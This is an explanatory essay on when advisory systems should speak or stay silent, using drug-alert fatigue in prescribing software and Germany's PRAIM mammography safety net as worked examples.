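# Should advisory AI systems stay silent unless they add new information?

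## What it means for an adviser to speak only when it adds something

An advisory system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors see warnings about dangerous drug combinations as they prescribe, pilots get warnings from the aircraft's computers, and security staff get them from programs that monitor a company's network. Newer systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can comment on almost anything a person writes. A designer can make the system advise on every case or give *selective advice*, meaning advice only in cases where the designer expects it to improve the person's decision.

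Selective advice is appealing mainly because people have limited attention. An *alert* is a message a system sends unasked to draw a person's attention to a possible problem. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, uses the word similarly, as a generic term for cockpit indications of an abnormal condition. An *interruptive alert*, such as a pop-up, is one the person must deal with before continuing. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site, cites a hospital where the monitors on 66 intensive-care beds generated more than 2 million alerts in a month. Too many alerts usually lead to *alert fatigue*, a decline in attention to alerts that follows from receiving many useless ones. Its visible symptom is the *override*, when a person dismisses an alert without doing what it advises. Clinicians override most of the drug warnings they see.

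### Three meanings of "new"

The instruction "speak only when you have something new to add" is not entirely clear, because "new" can mean that nobody has said the thing before, that the person has not already worked it out, or that it could change what the person does.

Suppose a doctor is about to prescribe a blood thinner to a patient on aspirin. An alert that the combination raises the risk of bleeding tells the doctor nothing new, even if it is the first mention of bleeding that day, because every doctor knows this. A note that the patient's last kidney test was on Tuesday rather than Monday may be new to the doctor, but it doesn't affect the treatment. If the doctor hasn't seen a kidney result that calls for half the dose, reporting it adds information that matters for treatment.

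The easiest test for software is whether a point has come up before, since that only takes a log of past messages. It is also the poorest test, because a repeated warning is useful to someone who has forgotten it, and a point that hasn't come up can still be obvious. A system needs some estimate of the person's own conclusions to check what they already know. It also needs to know the choices and their consequences to check whether a message could change the decision.

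Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put the last two ideas into one formula. They define the value of a signal as the amount by which it would cut the expected loss from a decision if the person used it perfectly, compared with deciding on no information at all. Write v(H) for the value of what the human knows and v(A, H) for the value of human and AI information together. The AI's marginal value is then

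v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

A very accurate AI can have a marginal value near zero if it mostly repeats evidence the person already has. An AI whose evidence is too weak to act on alone can still have a high marginal value if that evidence is new to the person. Suppose that 1 patient in 100 has a disease and that treatment makes sense once the probability passes 50%. The doctor's examination and the AI's reading of the records each find an independent sign that is 20 times as common in the sick as in the healthy. Either sign alone raises the probability to about 17%, which is too low to justify treatment, but both together raise it to about 80%.

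These values are upper limits, because people often fail to use what a system shows them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available decision-relevant information, while people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people could see the predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%. Any sensible rule for speaking therefore has to allow for the fact that a message can be new, correct and decisive but achieve little.

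### Why rare problems produce mostly false alarms

A *false alarm* is an alert about a problem that doesn't exist. A *miss* is a real problem that the system fails to flag. If the problem is rare, even a fairly good detector will produce far more false alarms than correct alerts.

Imagine 1,000 cases, of which 10 contain a real problem. The system catches 80% of the real problems and wrongly flags 10% of everything else.

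| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No problem | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that report a real problem. Here it is 8 out of 107, or about one in thirteen (7.5%). If 100 in 1,000 cases contained a problem, the same detector would produce 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, a positive predictive value of 47%. To make half of the alerts correct when problems are as rare as in the table, the designer would have to cut false alerts from 10% of the sound cases to about 0.8%. The usual way to do that is to require stronger evidence before alerting, but the detector would then miss some of the 8 problems it now catches.

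The chance that a case hides a problem falls from 1% before the system runs to about 0.2% if the system stays silent. But the 2 problem cases in the silent column are a fifth of all the real problems, and nothing distinguishes them from the other 891 silent cases.

People respond to the two columns in different ways. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes *compliance* (acting when the system alerts) from *reliance* (taking no precaution when it is silent). In the example, compliance usually wastes effort, while reliance is nearly always safe but occasionally has very serious consequences. The two also interact, since laboratory experiments have found that false alarms can weaken reliance as well as compliance.

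Positive predictive value doesn't measure whether an alert is useful, though. A *nuisance alert* is technically correct but of no use to the person at that moment, like the bleeding warning to the doctor who has already allowed for bleeding. It counts as a success because the problem it reports is real, so a system could score 100% on this measure even if none of its alerts were useful.

### When an interruption pays

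A better rule starts from the person's likely mistake. The adviser should speak when

q × a × L > c.

Here q is the chance that the person is about to make an error the adviser has spotted, a is the chance that the person heeds the advice, L is the loss avoided if they do, and c is the loss caused by interrupting. Nuisance alerts fail this test even when they are accurate, because q is close to zero when the person is already dealing with the problem.

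Suppose the chance of an error, q, is 2%, the error would take 300 minutes to fix, and the interruption takes 1 minute. If people heed half of such alerts, each alert saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 300 = 3 minutes on average, so it is worth giving even though 99 in 100 correct nothing. If people heed only one in ten, the average saving drops to 0.6 minutes and the alert is no longer worth giving. The break-even heed rate is about 17%.

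The drop in a from 50% to 10% comes mostly from the person's experience with earlier alerts. Someone who has opened dozens of empty alerts will reasonably start to skip them, whatever the quality of the next one. Past false alarms can therefore make a useful alert not worth giving. Each false alarm wastes a minute and also lowers a for every later alert. A designer who judges alerts one at a time will miss this second effect and approve too many of them.

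The early statement of weighing help against interruption dates from 1999. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had opened and offered to find the right page of the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help and acted only if the expected value of acting beat that of doing nothing. The two are equal at a threshold probability, which Horvitz calls p*. In plain terms,

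p* = cost of unwanted help ÷ (cost of unwanted help + benefit of wanted help).

If unwanted help does 1 unit of harm and wanted help brings 4 units of benefit, the program should act when the probability that the user wants help is above 20%. This threshold rises when the user is deep in another task, because unwanted help then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry and would suffer more from the lack of help. Horvitz also added the option of asking the user first, which does less harm than a wrong action but brings less benefit than a right one. The program then has two thresholds, and it does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the higher one. Users spent more time on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when the message was longer.

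LookOut did the work itself once it decided to act, but an adviser has to persuade someone, so the rule above needs the extra factor a. Both q and a are hard to know in advance. A designer can estimate q by running the system in *shadow mode*, which means recording its outputs without showing them to the user. Shadow mode cannot measure a, because nobody sees the advice. Some of the later experiments estimate both q and a from data.

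The term c also has to cover more than lost minutes. The simple rule leaves out people who had the right answer and are talked out of it. If that happens in 1% of interruptions and again loses 300 minutes each time, it adds 3 minutes to c, and the worthwhile alert in the example is no longer worth sending. Correct advice can also do harm. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. At critical moments, an AI showed them the best move in some games, only flagged the moment as critical in others, and gave no help in the rest. Players who were shown the best move played that move well, but they made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. The flag alone led to better play afterwards, and for expert players it brought over 70% of the benefit of being shown the move. Both kinds of help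 still beat no help. Advice can therefore harm later decisions that the adviser said nothing about, and c should include that harm.

The rule's outcome also depends on whose loss L measures. According to a 2016 commentary cited by PSNet, developers hesitate to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient is harmed without a warning. The developer may be sued over a missed warning, but other people lose the time spent on false alarms. A vendor that faithfully applies the rule to its own losses can therefore produce far too many alerts.

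Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether people accept an AI's advice more often if it sometimes withholds advice. In their preregistered experiment, 455 people each made eight personal-finance decisions, choosing alone first and then seeing the AI's response. One group got advice every time, while the other got none on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups got advice on the same terms for the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people took it. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance was 38.2% after constant advice and 53.3% after selective advice. Among everyone else it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

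The gain among the self-rated experts seems to come from preventing a decline. When their first answer was wrong, acceptance under constant advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% during the session, while under selective advice it rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. These are small groups in a fifteen-minute online task, and the constant adviser twice recommended an alternative that was no better than a good first choice, which is close to a nuisance alert. Still, the experts became less willing to accept constant advice even though all of it was sound, so accuracy alone may not be enough to keep them accepting it.

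### The objection that agreement is also information

The rule seems wrong to treat an adviser who agrees as having nothing to say, because agreement can be evidence that the person is right. Suppose a person is 80% sure of an answer, or odds of 4 to 1. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time considers the same question and agrees. Agreement is four times as likely if the person is right as if the person is wrong, so the odds become 16 to 1, and the person should now be about 94% sure.

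Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect synergy. Other people's reports can raise someone's confidence above the level that any of them started with, so a person who is 80% sure can become more than 80% sure on learning that someone else is also 80% sure. Easwaran and colleagues count this as an advantage of their updating rules over rivals that lack it, though it may seem odd. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that a rule of this kind makes sense, at least for opinions about objective chances, because it in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

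The extra confidence from an adviser's agreement can change what people do. A doctor who orders another test whenever confidence is below 90% would order it at 80%, but skip it if the adviser's agreement raised confidence to 94%. An adviser that speaks only to object seems to lose the benefit of avoiding that test.

How much an adviser's agreement is worth depends heavily on whether its evidence is independent of the person's. If the adviser echoes the person's own evidence half the time, agreement should raise the person's confidence from 80% to about 86%. If it always does, agreement shouldn't raise it at all. A physician who has read a lab result, for example, should feel hardly any surer when an AI agrees based on the same result. People are bad at making this correction. Amin and colleagues build their model around *correlation neglect*, the habit of treating two opinions as separate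 evidence when both rest on the same facts. In the model, people with this habit still gain from AI advice when the overlap is small. At middling overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse because they count the shared evidence twice, and it is best to withhold its advice until it becomes much more capable. At high overlap, they never do best with the AI's help.

The main reply to the objection is that a person can learn that an adviser agrees without being told. If the adviser always speaks when it disagrees, and the person knows this and knows that the adviser has checked the case, then silence means agreement. The arithmetic again gives 94%, without an interruption. Correlation neglect can still occur, because people can read too much into silence, as they can with stated agreement.

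Computer scientists have worked out precisely when this inference holds. In *Silence*, Goren and Moses (2018) studied networks in which computers leave out some messages to reduce traffic. Suppose one computer must send a message by a known time if some condition is false. If the sender and the link are reliable and the time passes without a message, the receiver can conclude that the condition is true. If the sender might crash, the receiver can conclude only that the condition is true or that something has failed. Goren and Moses point out that silence is informative only if a message would have arrived under some other circumstances.

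The reply is a good one, but it is hard to reconcile with the decision rule. An adviser that follows q × a × L > c sometimes stays silent when it disagrees, because the stakes are low or it expects the person to ignore it. If it withholds half of its disagreements for such reasons, it will be silent after 90% of the person's right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, and its silence should raise confidence in an answer from 80% to only about 86%. Tuning a system to interrupt as little as possible therefore requires different settings from tuning it to make its silence as informative as possible. Someone who has heard only that the system "speaks up when it matters" can't tell which they have.

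### What silence leaves open

When an adviser is silent, the user can't tell whether it has checked the case and agrees, is unsure, or isn't working. Agreement is a reason to go ahead, but the adviser's uncertainty is no reason to relax, and if the system is broken, people need to return to whatever checks they made before they had it. If the system has an *inhibit*, logic that holds back an alert under set conditions such as during takeoff, silence can also mean that it has found a problem and is holding the message.

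If the system in the 1,000-case example stops without anyone noticing, every case is silent and 10 of them contain a problem, so the risk in a silent case rises from 0.2% to 1%. A working system that alerts on about 11% of cases has only about a 5% chance of staying silent for 27 cases in a row, so staff who handle dozens of cases a day would probably start to suspect a fault. If the system normally alerted on only 1% of cases, it would take about 300 silent cases in a row before the silence was equally unlikely. The more needless alerts a designer removes, the longer a breakdown can go unnoticed, unless something else reveals it.

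People sometimes misread an assistant's silence. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes an assistant that watched people explore a public data dashboard and chose about every fifteen seconds whether to stay silent, ask or help, the same three options as in LookOut. Three of the 16 participants at first mistook its silences for lag or for waiting to be asked, and one wondered, "why is it taking so long?" The researchers then showed participants a log of when the assistant had considered speaking but stayed silent, and why. The three now described the silence as a decision, and all 16 rated the log as helpful for understanding how the assistant decided. The log did not settle whether the silence was right, and one participant who understood the assistant's reason would still have preferred confirmation of being in the right place. The study was small and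 used guided sessions of about 90 minutes, and busy professionals may never open such a log.

Stating uncertainty does not fully solve the problem either. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an AI for policy and development research that says when its evidence is insufficient and briefly explains why. Some users saw this as a safeguard against made-up answers, but others saw it as a limitation, and one threatened to use Google instead. Wolczynski and colleagues warn that withholding advice without explanation invites people to see failure or incompetence. In their own experiment, participants read beforehand that the AI would advise only when its input was judged beneficial, and the AI displayed "No advice available" when it gave none. The researchers had actually chosen at random when to withhold advice, so anyone who took its absence as approval of their answer was mistaken.

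The common remedy is a *status signal*, a quiet sign that the system is running and has checked the case, such as the green tick in one of the medical systems examined later. LookOut had something similar. In manual mode, it could put a red check mark on its icon when it would have acted, and users could hover over the icon to see the action. A sign like this is easy to ignore, so it keeps c low. Its design determines what it rules out. A light that shows only that the program is running does not prove that it has checked this case. A tick that appears after every completed check does, but agreement and uncertainty look the same unless uncertain cases get a different mark.

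## Drug warnings in prescribing software

When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks it against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies, using tables of drugs that interact or resemble one another. Hospitals often buy these tables from a vendor. If the software finds a match, a pop-up warning blocks the order until the doctor cancels the order or overrides the warning, usually by picking a reason from a menu.

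### Why the warning fires when the doctor already knows

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examines allergy warnings at a 1,306-bed teaching hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. The hospital's software warns of a "definite" match if the ordered drug is on the patient's allergy list, a "probable" match if it belongs to the same class as a listed drug, and a "possible" match if the two drugs only share a wider allergen group.

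Suppose a patient's record lists morphine as an allergy because it once made them itch. A doctor later prescribes codeine, and the patient takes it without trouble. At the next admission, another doctor orders codeine. Because morphine and codeine are both opioids, the software's allergy rule finds a probable match and shows a warning. The hospital's records show that the patient has taken codeine safely, but the rule doesn't use them, so the warning will appear every time a doctor orders codeine for this patient. The rule also doesn't estimate what the doctor already knows or whether the warning could change the order.

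If the itch from an opioid was only a side effect, the patient has no allergy and the warning is a false alarm. If the patient is mildly sensitive and the doctor has allowed for it, the warning is a nuisance alert. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed a clinician in Boston who complained that staff had long ago entered opioid itching as an allergy, and that the pop-up came back with every opioid order.

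Such cases are common. In 2023 the Alabama software produced 101,492 allergy alerts for 9,111 patients, about 11 each. Fewer than 10% of the alerts were definite matches. In 70% of the alerts the patient had received the ordered drug before, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts.

When prescribing software gives no warning, the doctor can infer only that no rule matched the data on file. An allergy that nobody recorded, for example, triggers no warning. Mayo Clinic has a separate pop-up that prompts staff to verify a patient's allergy list. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that this pop-up appeared about 101,000 times in six months and that staff overrode it 98% of the time. One reason is that doctors can see the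 pop-up before the nurse or pharmacist has finished verifying the list.

### How often clinicians override, and what drives it

A 2006 review put override rates for drug alerts between 49% and 96%. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found nearly the same range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies. Hospitals differ in how many alerts they filter out. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary-care practices that had already screened out many unimportant interaction warnings, and clinicians accepted 40% of the rest. Researchers also count overrides differently. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counts a warning as overridden if the physician cancels the order but enters the same prescription again within 48 hours, as many physicians did. A simple log would have counted those warnings as accepted.

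*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined why clinicians stop responding to alerts. The study used records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. These covered about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million clinical reminders, which are prompts about recommended care such as a flu vaccine. The study tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One was overload, meaning clinicians have too much to sort through and can't pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, meaning they get used to a particular alert and stop responding to it.

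The results fit overload better than desensitisation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, on average, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Desensitisation should cause acceptance of a new reminder to fall after the first months, but this happened with only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for the flu vaccine, which many patients had probably received elsewhere by late in the season.

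These figures for reminders are weaker evidence about drug warnings. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance could hardly fall further, and its link with repetition was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The researchers also compared different clinicians, not the same clinician under light and heavy loads. Those who received more reminders may have received worse ones, and nobody could judge the quality of more than a million alerts by hand. Desensitisation may still occur elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to pop-ups recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

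If a clinician overrode a drug alert and the software showed it again for the same patient that year, the clinician overrode it again 99.9% of the time. Nearly a third of drug alerts were repeats. The chance that the clinician heeds such a repeat, a, is therefore about 0.001 in the decision rule q × a × L > c. Even if the clinician is certainly making an error, the repeat is worth showing only if the loss it could avert is more than a thousand times the harm from the interruption.

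Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners' shorter training in pharmacology may partly explain the difference. If so, the same warning gives new information to some prescribers but not others, and a rule that ignores who is prescribing can't suit both groups.

### What an override can mean

The override rate overstates the share of alerts that are useless, because doctors also override some useful ones. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review in German, estimates that intensive-care doctors override about 90% of interaction warnings and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. On these estimates, out of 100 warnings, doctors rightly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14, which is more than the 10 or so they accept.

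The share of justified overrides varies widely by type of alert. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, chart reviewers judged 63% to 100% of overrides appropriate for allergy warnings, but 0% to 95% for interaction warnings. Each study set its own criteria, which probably explains part of the spread. In one intensive-care study, reviewers found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as heart damage, sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity.

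Doctors override many alerts with little thought. In Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had taken the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. If they were weighing each warning, a history of taking the drug should have made more difference. Physicians there told Masud and colleagues that they often expect the pop-up and select a meaningless reason, such as the default. The override log is therefore a poor guide to which of these alerts to remove, and the record of past doses is a much better one.

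A warning can be useful even when a doctor overrides it, for example if the doctor keeps the order but adds a blood test because of the warning. In Alabama, the most common reason prescribers gave, for 43% of overrides, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Some of them surely meant it, but the log doesn't record how many.

### Removing 13,000 alerts a month

Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, studied a Japanese university hospital that switched off two pop-ups. One appeared about 10,500 times a month and told doctors they were prescribing a "powerful drug", but didn't ask them to do anything about it. The other appeared about 2,500 times a month and warned that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription because it contained seven or more drugs. The government had introduced that penalty to discourage overprescribing.

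The researchers also surveyed the hospital's 615 doctors and dentists, but only a quarter replied. Of the 150 respondents who prescribed, 81% agreed that the number of alerts was excessive, and 55% sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them. But 76% found alerts useful, and 39% said an alert had stopped a prescribing error critical to a patient's safety. The survey supposedly guided the removal of the two pop-ups, but according to the paper's own dates, it took place in February 2022, just after the removal. The complaints may therefore come from prescribers who no longer saw either pop-up.

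Takizawa and colleagues used an interrupted time series to check whether prescribing changed. They modelled monthly rates for a year before and a year after the removal, and tested for a sudden jump at that point and a change in slope. Their summary reports no significant change in prescribing, but their detailed results don't quite agree. The share of prescriptions with powerful drugs did not jump, but its trend turned slightly downward (p = 0.011). The share with seven or more drugs jumped by about half a percentage point (p = 0.0096). The second pop-up was meant only to discourage such prescriptions, so it may have been having some effect. The study had no comparison hospital and overlapped with the pandemic, so it is hard to attribute either change to the removal.

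The hospital observed no patient harm from the change, but this is weak evidence about rare harms. If the removal caused three serious injuries a year on average, there would be a 5% chance of a year with none. That calculation optimistically assumes staff would notice every injury and trace it to a missing pop-up. The hospital had chosen these two alerts because it expected little risk from dropping them, so the result does not apply to warnings about dangerous interactions.

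The removal saved very little time. Khan and Schnipper cite a health system where about 53,000 interruptive alerts a month took up 71 hours of staff time, or just under five seconds each. At that rate, 13,000 pop-ups take about 17 hours a month, which is less than two minutes for each of the 615 doctors and dentists. The larger benefit would be doctors reading the remaining alerts more carefully. Takizawa and colleagues could not measure this, because the hospital's software kept no record of the alerts it showed.

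### Ways to aim warnings better

Software with *severity tiers* interrupts prescribers only for the most dangerous drug combinations and shows other warnings less prominently or not at all. Khan and Schnipper cite earlier research in which tiering raised acceptance of both severe and moderate interaction alerts. Poly and colleagues recommend alerts that block the order for the two more serious of three levels and a passive message for the least serious.

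The best evidence for this approach comes from a randomised trial with 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive-care units. The units switched at different times to software that warned only about combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, patients then received 12% to 14% fewer of these combinations, staff monitored more of the remaining ones properly, and stays in intensive care became shorter. Only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so some of the improvement may have come from introducing alerts in the other four. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the researchers published one list of combinations that need alerts and another of those that don't. Lists like these help doctors interpret silence, because they can look up which combinations the software doesn't warn about.

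Hospitals can also retire an alert altogether. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired irrelevant alerts. Retiring alerts can lower the rate this much even if pharmacists pay no more attention to those that remain. If they accept 7 alerts in 100, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they then accept 7 in 50, which is an override rate of 86%. Retiring alerts may still be worth the effort, because a few can account for many of the overrides. At Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, in a count that left out drug-interaction and allergy warnings.

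For the patient who tolerates codeine, the obvious remedy is to have the alert rule check past doses. Masud and colleagues estimate that this could safely suppress 52% to 70% of allergy alerts. The lower figure is more believable because the higher one also includes alerts for patients who had taken the drug only before staff recorded the allergy, and one of those doses may have caused the reaction.

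A later dose without a recorded reaction is better evidence of tolerance, but not proof. Staff may have missed a mild or delayed reaction, or given the drug under a special protocol for allergic patients. Some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in people who tolerated them before. Poly and colleagues describe a patient who developed a rash after a doctor overrode a vancomycin warning because the patient had taken the drug safely before. At two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that allergy alerts were the type that clinicians most often overrode inappropriately. Masud and colleagues suggest exceptions for risky drugs, and a passive note about the patient's history in place of the pop-up. Their study used only past records, so it did not test how suppressing alerts affects patients.

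Machine learning can help find exclusions that experts overlook. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, trained models on nearly 3 million alerts from 2019 and 2020 to predict whether the user would accept each one. They then extracted simple rules for when acceptance was unlikely. One rule was that staff on the postpartum ward, whose patients had already given birth, rarely accepted a warning about taking anti-inflammatory painkillers in pregnancy. The method produced 1,727 suggestions. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that the hospital had made by hand, and clinicians endorsed another 20. Together, these 96 suggestions would have eliminated 9.3% of the alerts.

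Drug warnings contributed very little to that reduction. About 92% of it came from two administrative alerts, one about confirming that a patient had reached their bed and the other about an unfinished review of home medicines. The pregnancy warning would have appeared 462 fewer times out of 2,196. An earlier model by the same group, specifically for medication alerts, suppressed 54% of them in a test, including 430 that users had accepted, a false-negative rate of 0.9%. This rate treats users' past responses as the right answer, so suppressing a warning that a doctor wrongly overrode counts as correct.

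Several of the rejected suggestions would have silenced alerts for staff who might have needed training instead. One was to stop reminding staff at a particular hospital to record children's weights, because they rarely accepted the reminder. A clinician reviewing it thought the staff might need training. Another would have silenced a suicide-risk alert for providers from one mental-health department, and the reviewers again saw a case for retraining.

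By spring 2023, 702 of the 1,727 suggestions described situations that no longer triggered an alert, mostly because Vanderbilt had retired the alerts. A follow-up paper, *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), used a large language model to summarise the comments that users leave when they override alerts. Comments can give the reason for an override, which a record of clicks cannot. Vanderbilt University Medical Center said the team was also considering a study at several hospitals of how such changes affect patient care. The original analysis looked only at past data and could not answer that question.

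### The case for leaving warnings on

If a pop-up takes five seconds, nearly any warning about a serious reaction seems worth keeping. A warning that prevented one death in 100,000 appearances would take about 140 hours of staff time, which few people would call too much. The clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston accepted this reasoning and were willing to tolerate false alarms about serious dangers. The reasoning is weaker for a whole collection of warnings, because staff may click past the one that could prevent the death as automatically as they do the rest. Takizawa and colleagues found that in 13 of 66 Japanese incident reports from 2019 to 2021 involving medication and alerts, the alert was in place but staff had bypassed or overridden it.

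Too few alerts can also burden clinicians. One clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* needed six clicks to find one answer, and wanted to be alerted when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

Much of the resistance to removing warnings comes from fear of blame. A member of one of the Boston hospital's alert committees described the prevailing view as "over alerting is better than under alerting". Another told Khan and Schnipper of a fear that, without a pop-up, someone would miss something and the accreditor would cite the hospital for it. Staff meet monthly to review alerts with very low acceptance rates, usually 1% or less, but they retire at most two a month out of thousands. The committees that requested an alert are often reluctant to give it up.

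Some alerts also have legal backing. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* notes that certified electronic record systems in the US must include rule-based alerts. Tennessee law strongly encourages doctors to prescribe naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, so Vanderbilt kept a pop-up about the drug on prescription refills even though the hospital's experts disagreed about the pop-up's value.

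Masud and colleagues report that fear of liability discourages hospitals from disabling even alerts that have proved ineffective. The fear is understandable, because a lawyer can later point to a hospital's decision to delete a warning, while a doctor who clicks past the warning has taken on some of the responsibility. But fear of liability is a reason to keep every alert, however useless, so it is a poor basis for choosing between them. Masud and colleagues cite a 2011 article arguing that hospitals could reduce alert fatigue and still keep the risk of litigation low. Their own proposal, a passive note, might help because the warning would stay on the screen without halting the order.

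## A mammography system that speaks only when it disagrees with the radiologist

Prescribing software interrupts doctors with no record of what they have already considered. Breast screening can avoid this problem because a radiologist enters a verdict on every examination. Software can wait for that verdict and raise an alert only if its own assessment differs. PRAIM, a study within Germany's national screening programme, tried this approach. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*, report on the study's 461,818 women, aged 50 to 69, who were screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

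### How the safety net works

In the German programme, two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If either finds the images suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

The PRAIM sites added a program from the Berlin company Vara that scores how suspicious each examination looks and compares the score with two thresholds. Radiologists saw the results only if they chose to read in Vara's viewer instead of their usual one.

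| Software's rating | Share of examinations (target) | Before the radiologist reads | If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly unsuspicious | 60% | "Normal" tag | No alert |
| Uncertain | 38.5% | No tag | No alert |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | No tag | Alert, with the suspicious region marked |

Vara calls the alert in the bottom row the safety net. The radiologist reads the images and enters a verdict. If the verdict is "suspicious", no alert appears, whatever the score. If it is "unsuspicious" and the score is above the upper threshold, the viewer shows a warning, and the radiologist must either change the verdict or reject the warning. The software compares its own verdict with the one the radiologist has already entered, so unlike some algorithms in later experiments, it doesn't have to predict the radiologist's mistakes.

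A radiologist who clears an untagged examination and sees no alert learns only that the software didn't rate it among the most suspicious 1.5%. This is weak evidence that the software agrees, because it was uncertain about nearly all such examinations. Silence after a "suspicious" verdict is no evidence either way, because the safety net never responds to that verdict.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed this design, which they call decision referral, in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Vara funded their study and employs most of them. They tested the software on past mammograms, including some from two sites that had supplied no training data. At those two sites, a single radiologist had caught 87.2% of the cancers that two radiologists found together and had correctly cleared 93.4% of the healthy women. The software alone caught 84.6%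 of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women.

But the software beat the radiologists on the examinations where it was most confident. Leibig and colleagues simulated a system in which the software decided those cases and the radiologist decided the rest. The combination caught 89.8% of the cancers and cleared 94.3% of the healthy women. An adviser that is less accurate than the person overall can still help if it gives advice only where it is more reliable.

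The gain depends on the upper threshold. When Leibig and colleagues set the safety net to flag about 5% of healthy women instead of 2%, the combination caught 92.1% of the cancers but cleared only 92.1% of the healthy women, fewer than the radiologist alone. Their simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every warning and "normal" tag, so it could not show whether radiologists would do so in practice. The data included only cancers found at screening, so the simulation also could not show whether the software would find cancers that both radiologists had missed.

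Leibig and colleagues withhold the software's suspicious findings until the radiologist has decided, to avoid biasing the reading. Vara's company summary of the study, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, contrasts this with older computer-aided detection programs, which increased false positives.

### From 3,959 triggers to 204 cancers

The safety net produced the following results in PRAIM's AI group, the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists reported in Vara's viewer.

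| Step | Women | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the upper threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% of the group |
| Alert shown | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist changed the verdict | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

Eisemann and colleagues count the safety net as "triggered" when the score passes the threshold, but as "shown" only if a radiologist using Vara's viewer has called the examination unsuspicious. This is why 3,959 triggers led to only 2,233 alerts. In the other 1,726 cases, the radiologist had evidently already found the images suspicious. If the system had alerted on every high score, those cases would have made up 44% of all alerts and given the radiologist no new information. Waiting for the radiologist's verdict avoided them without requiring more accurate software.

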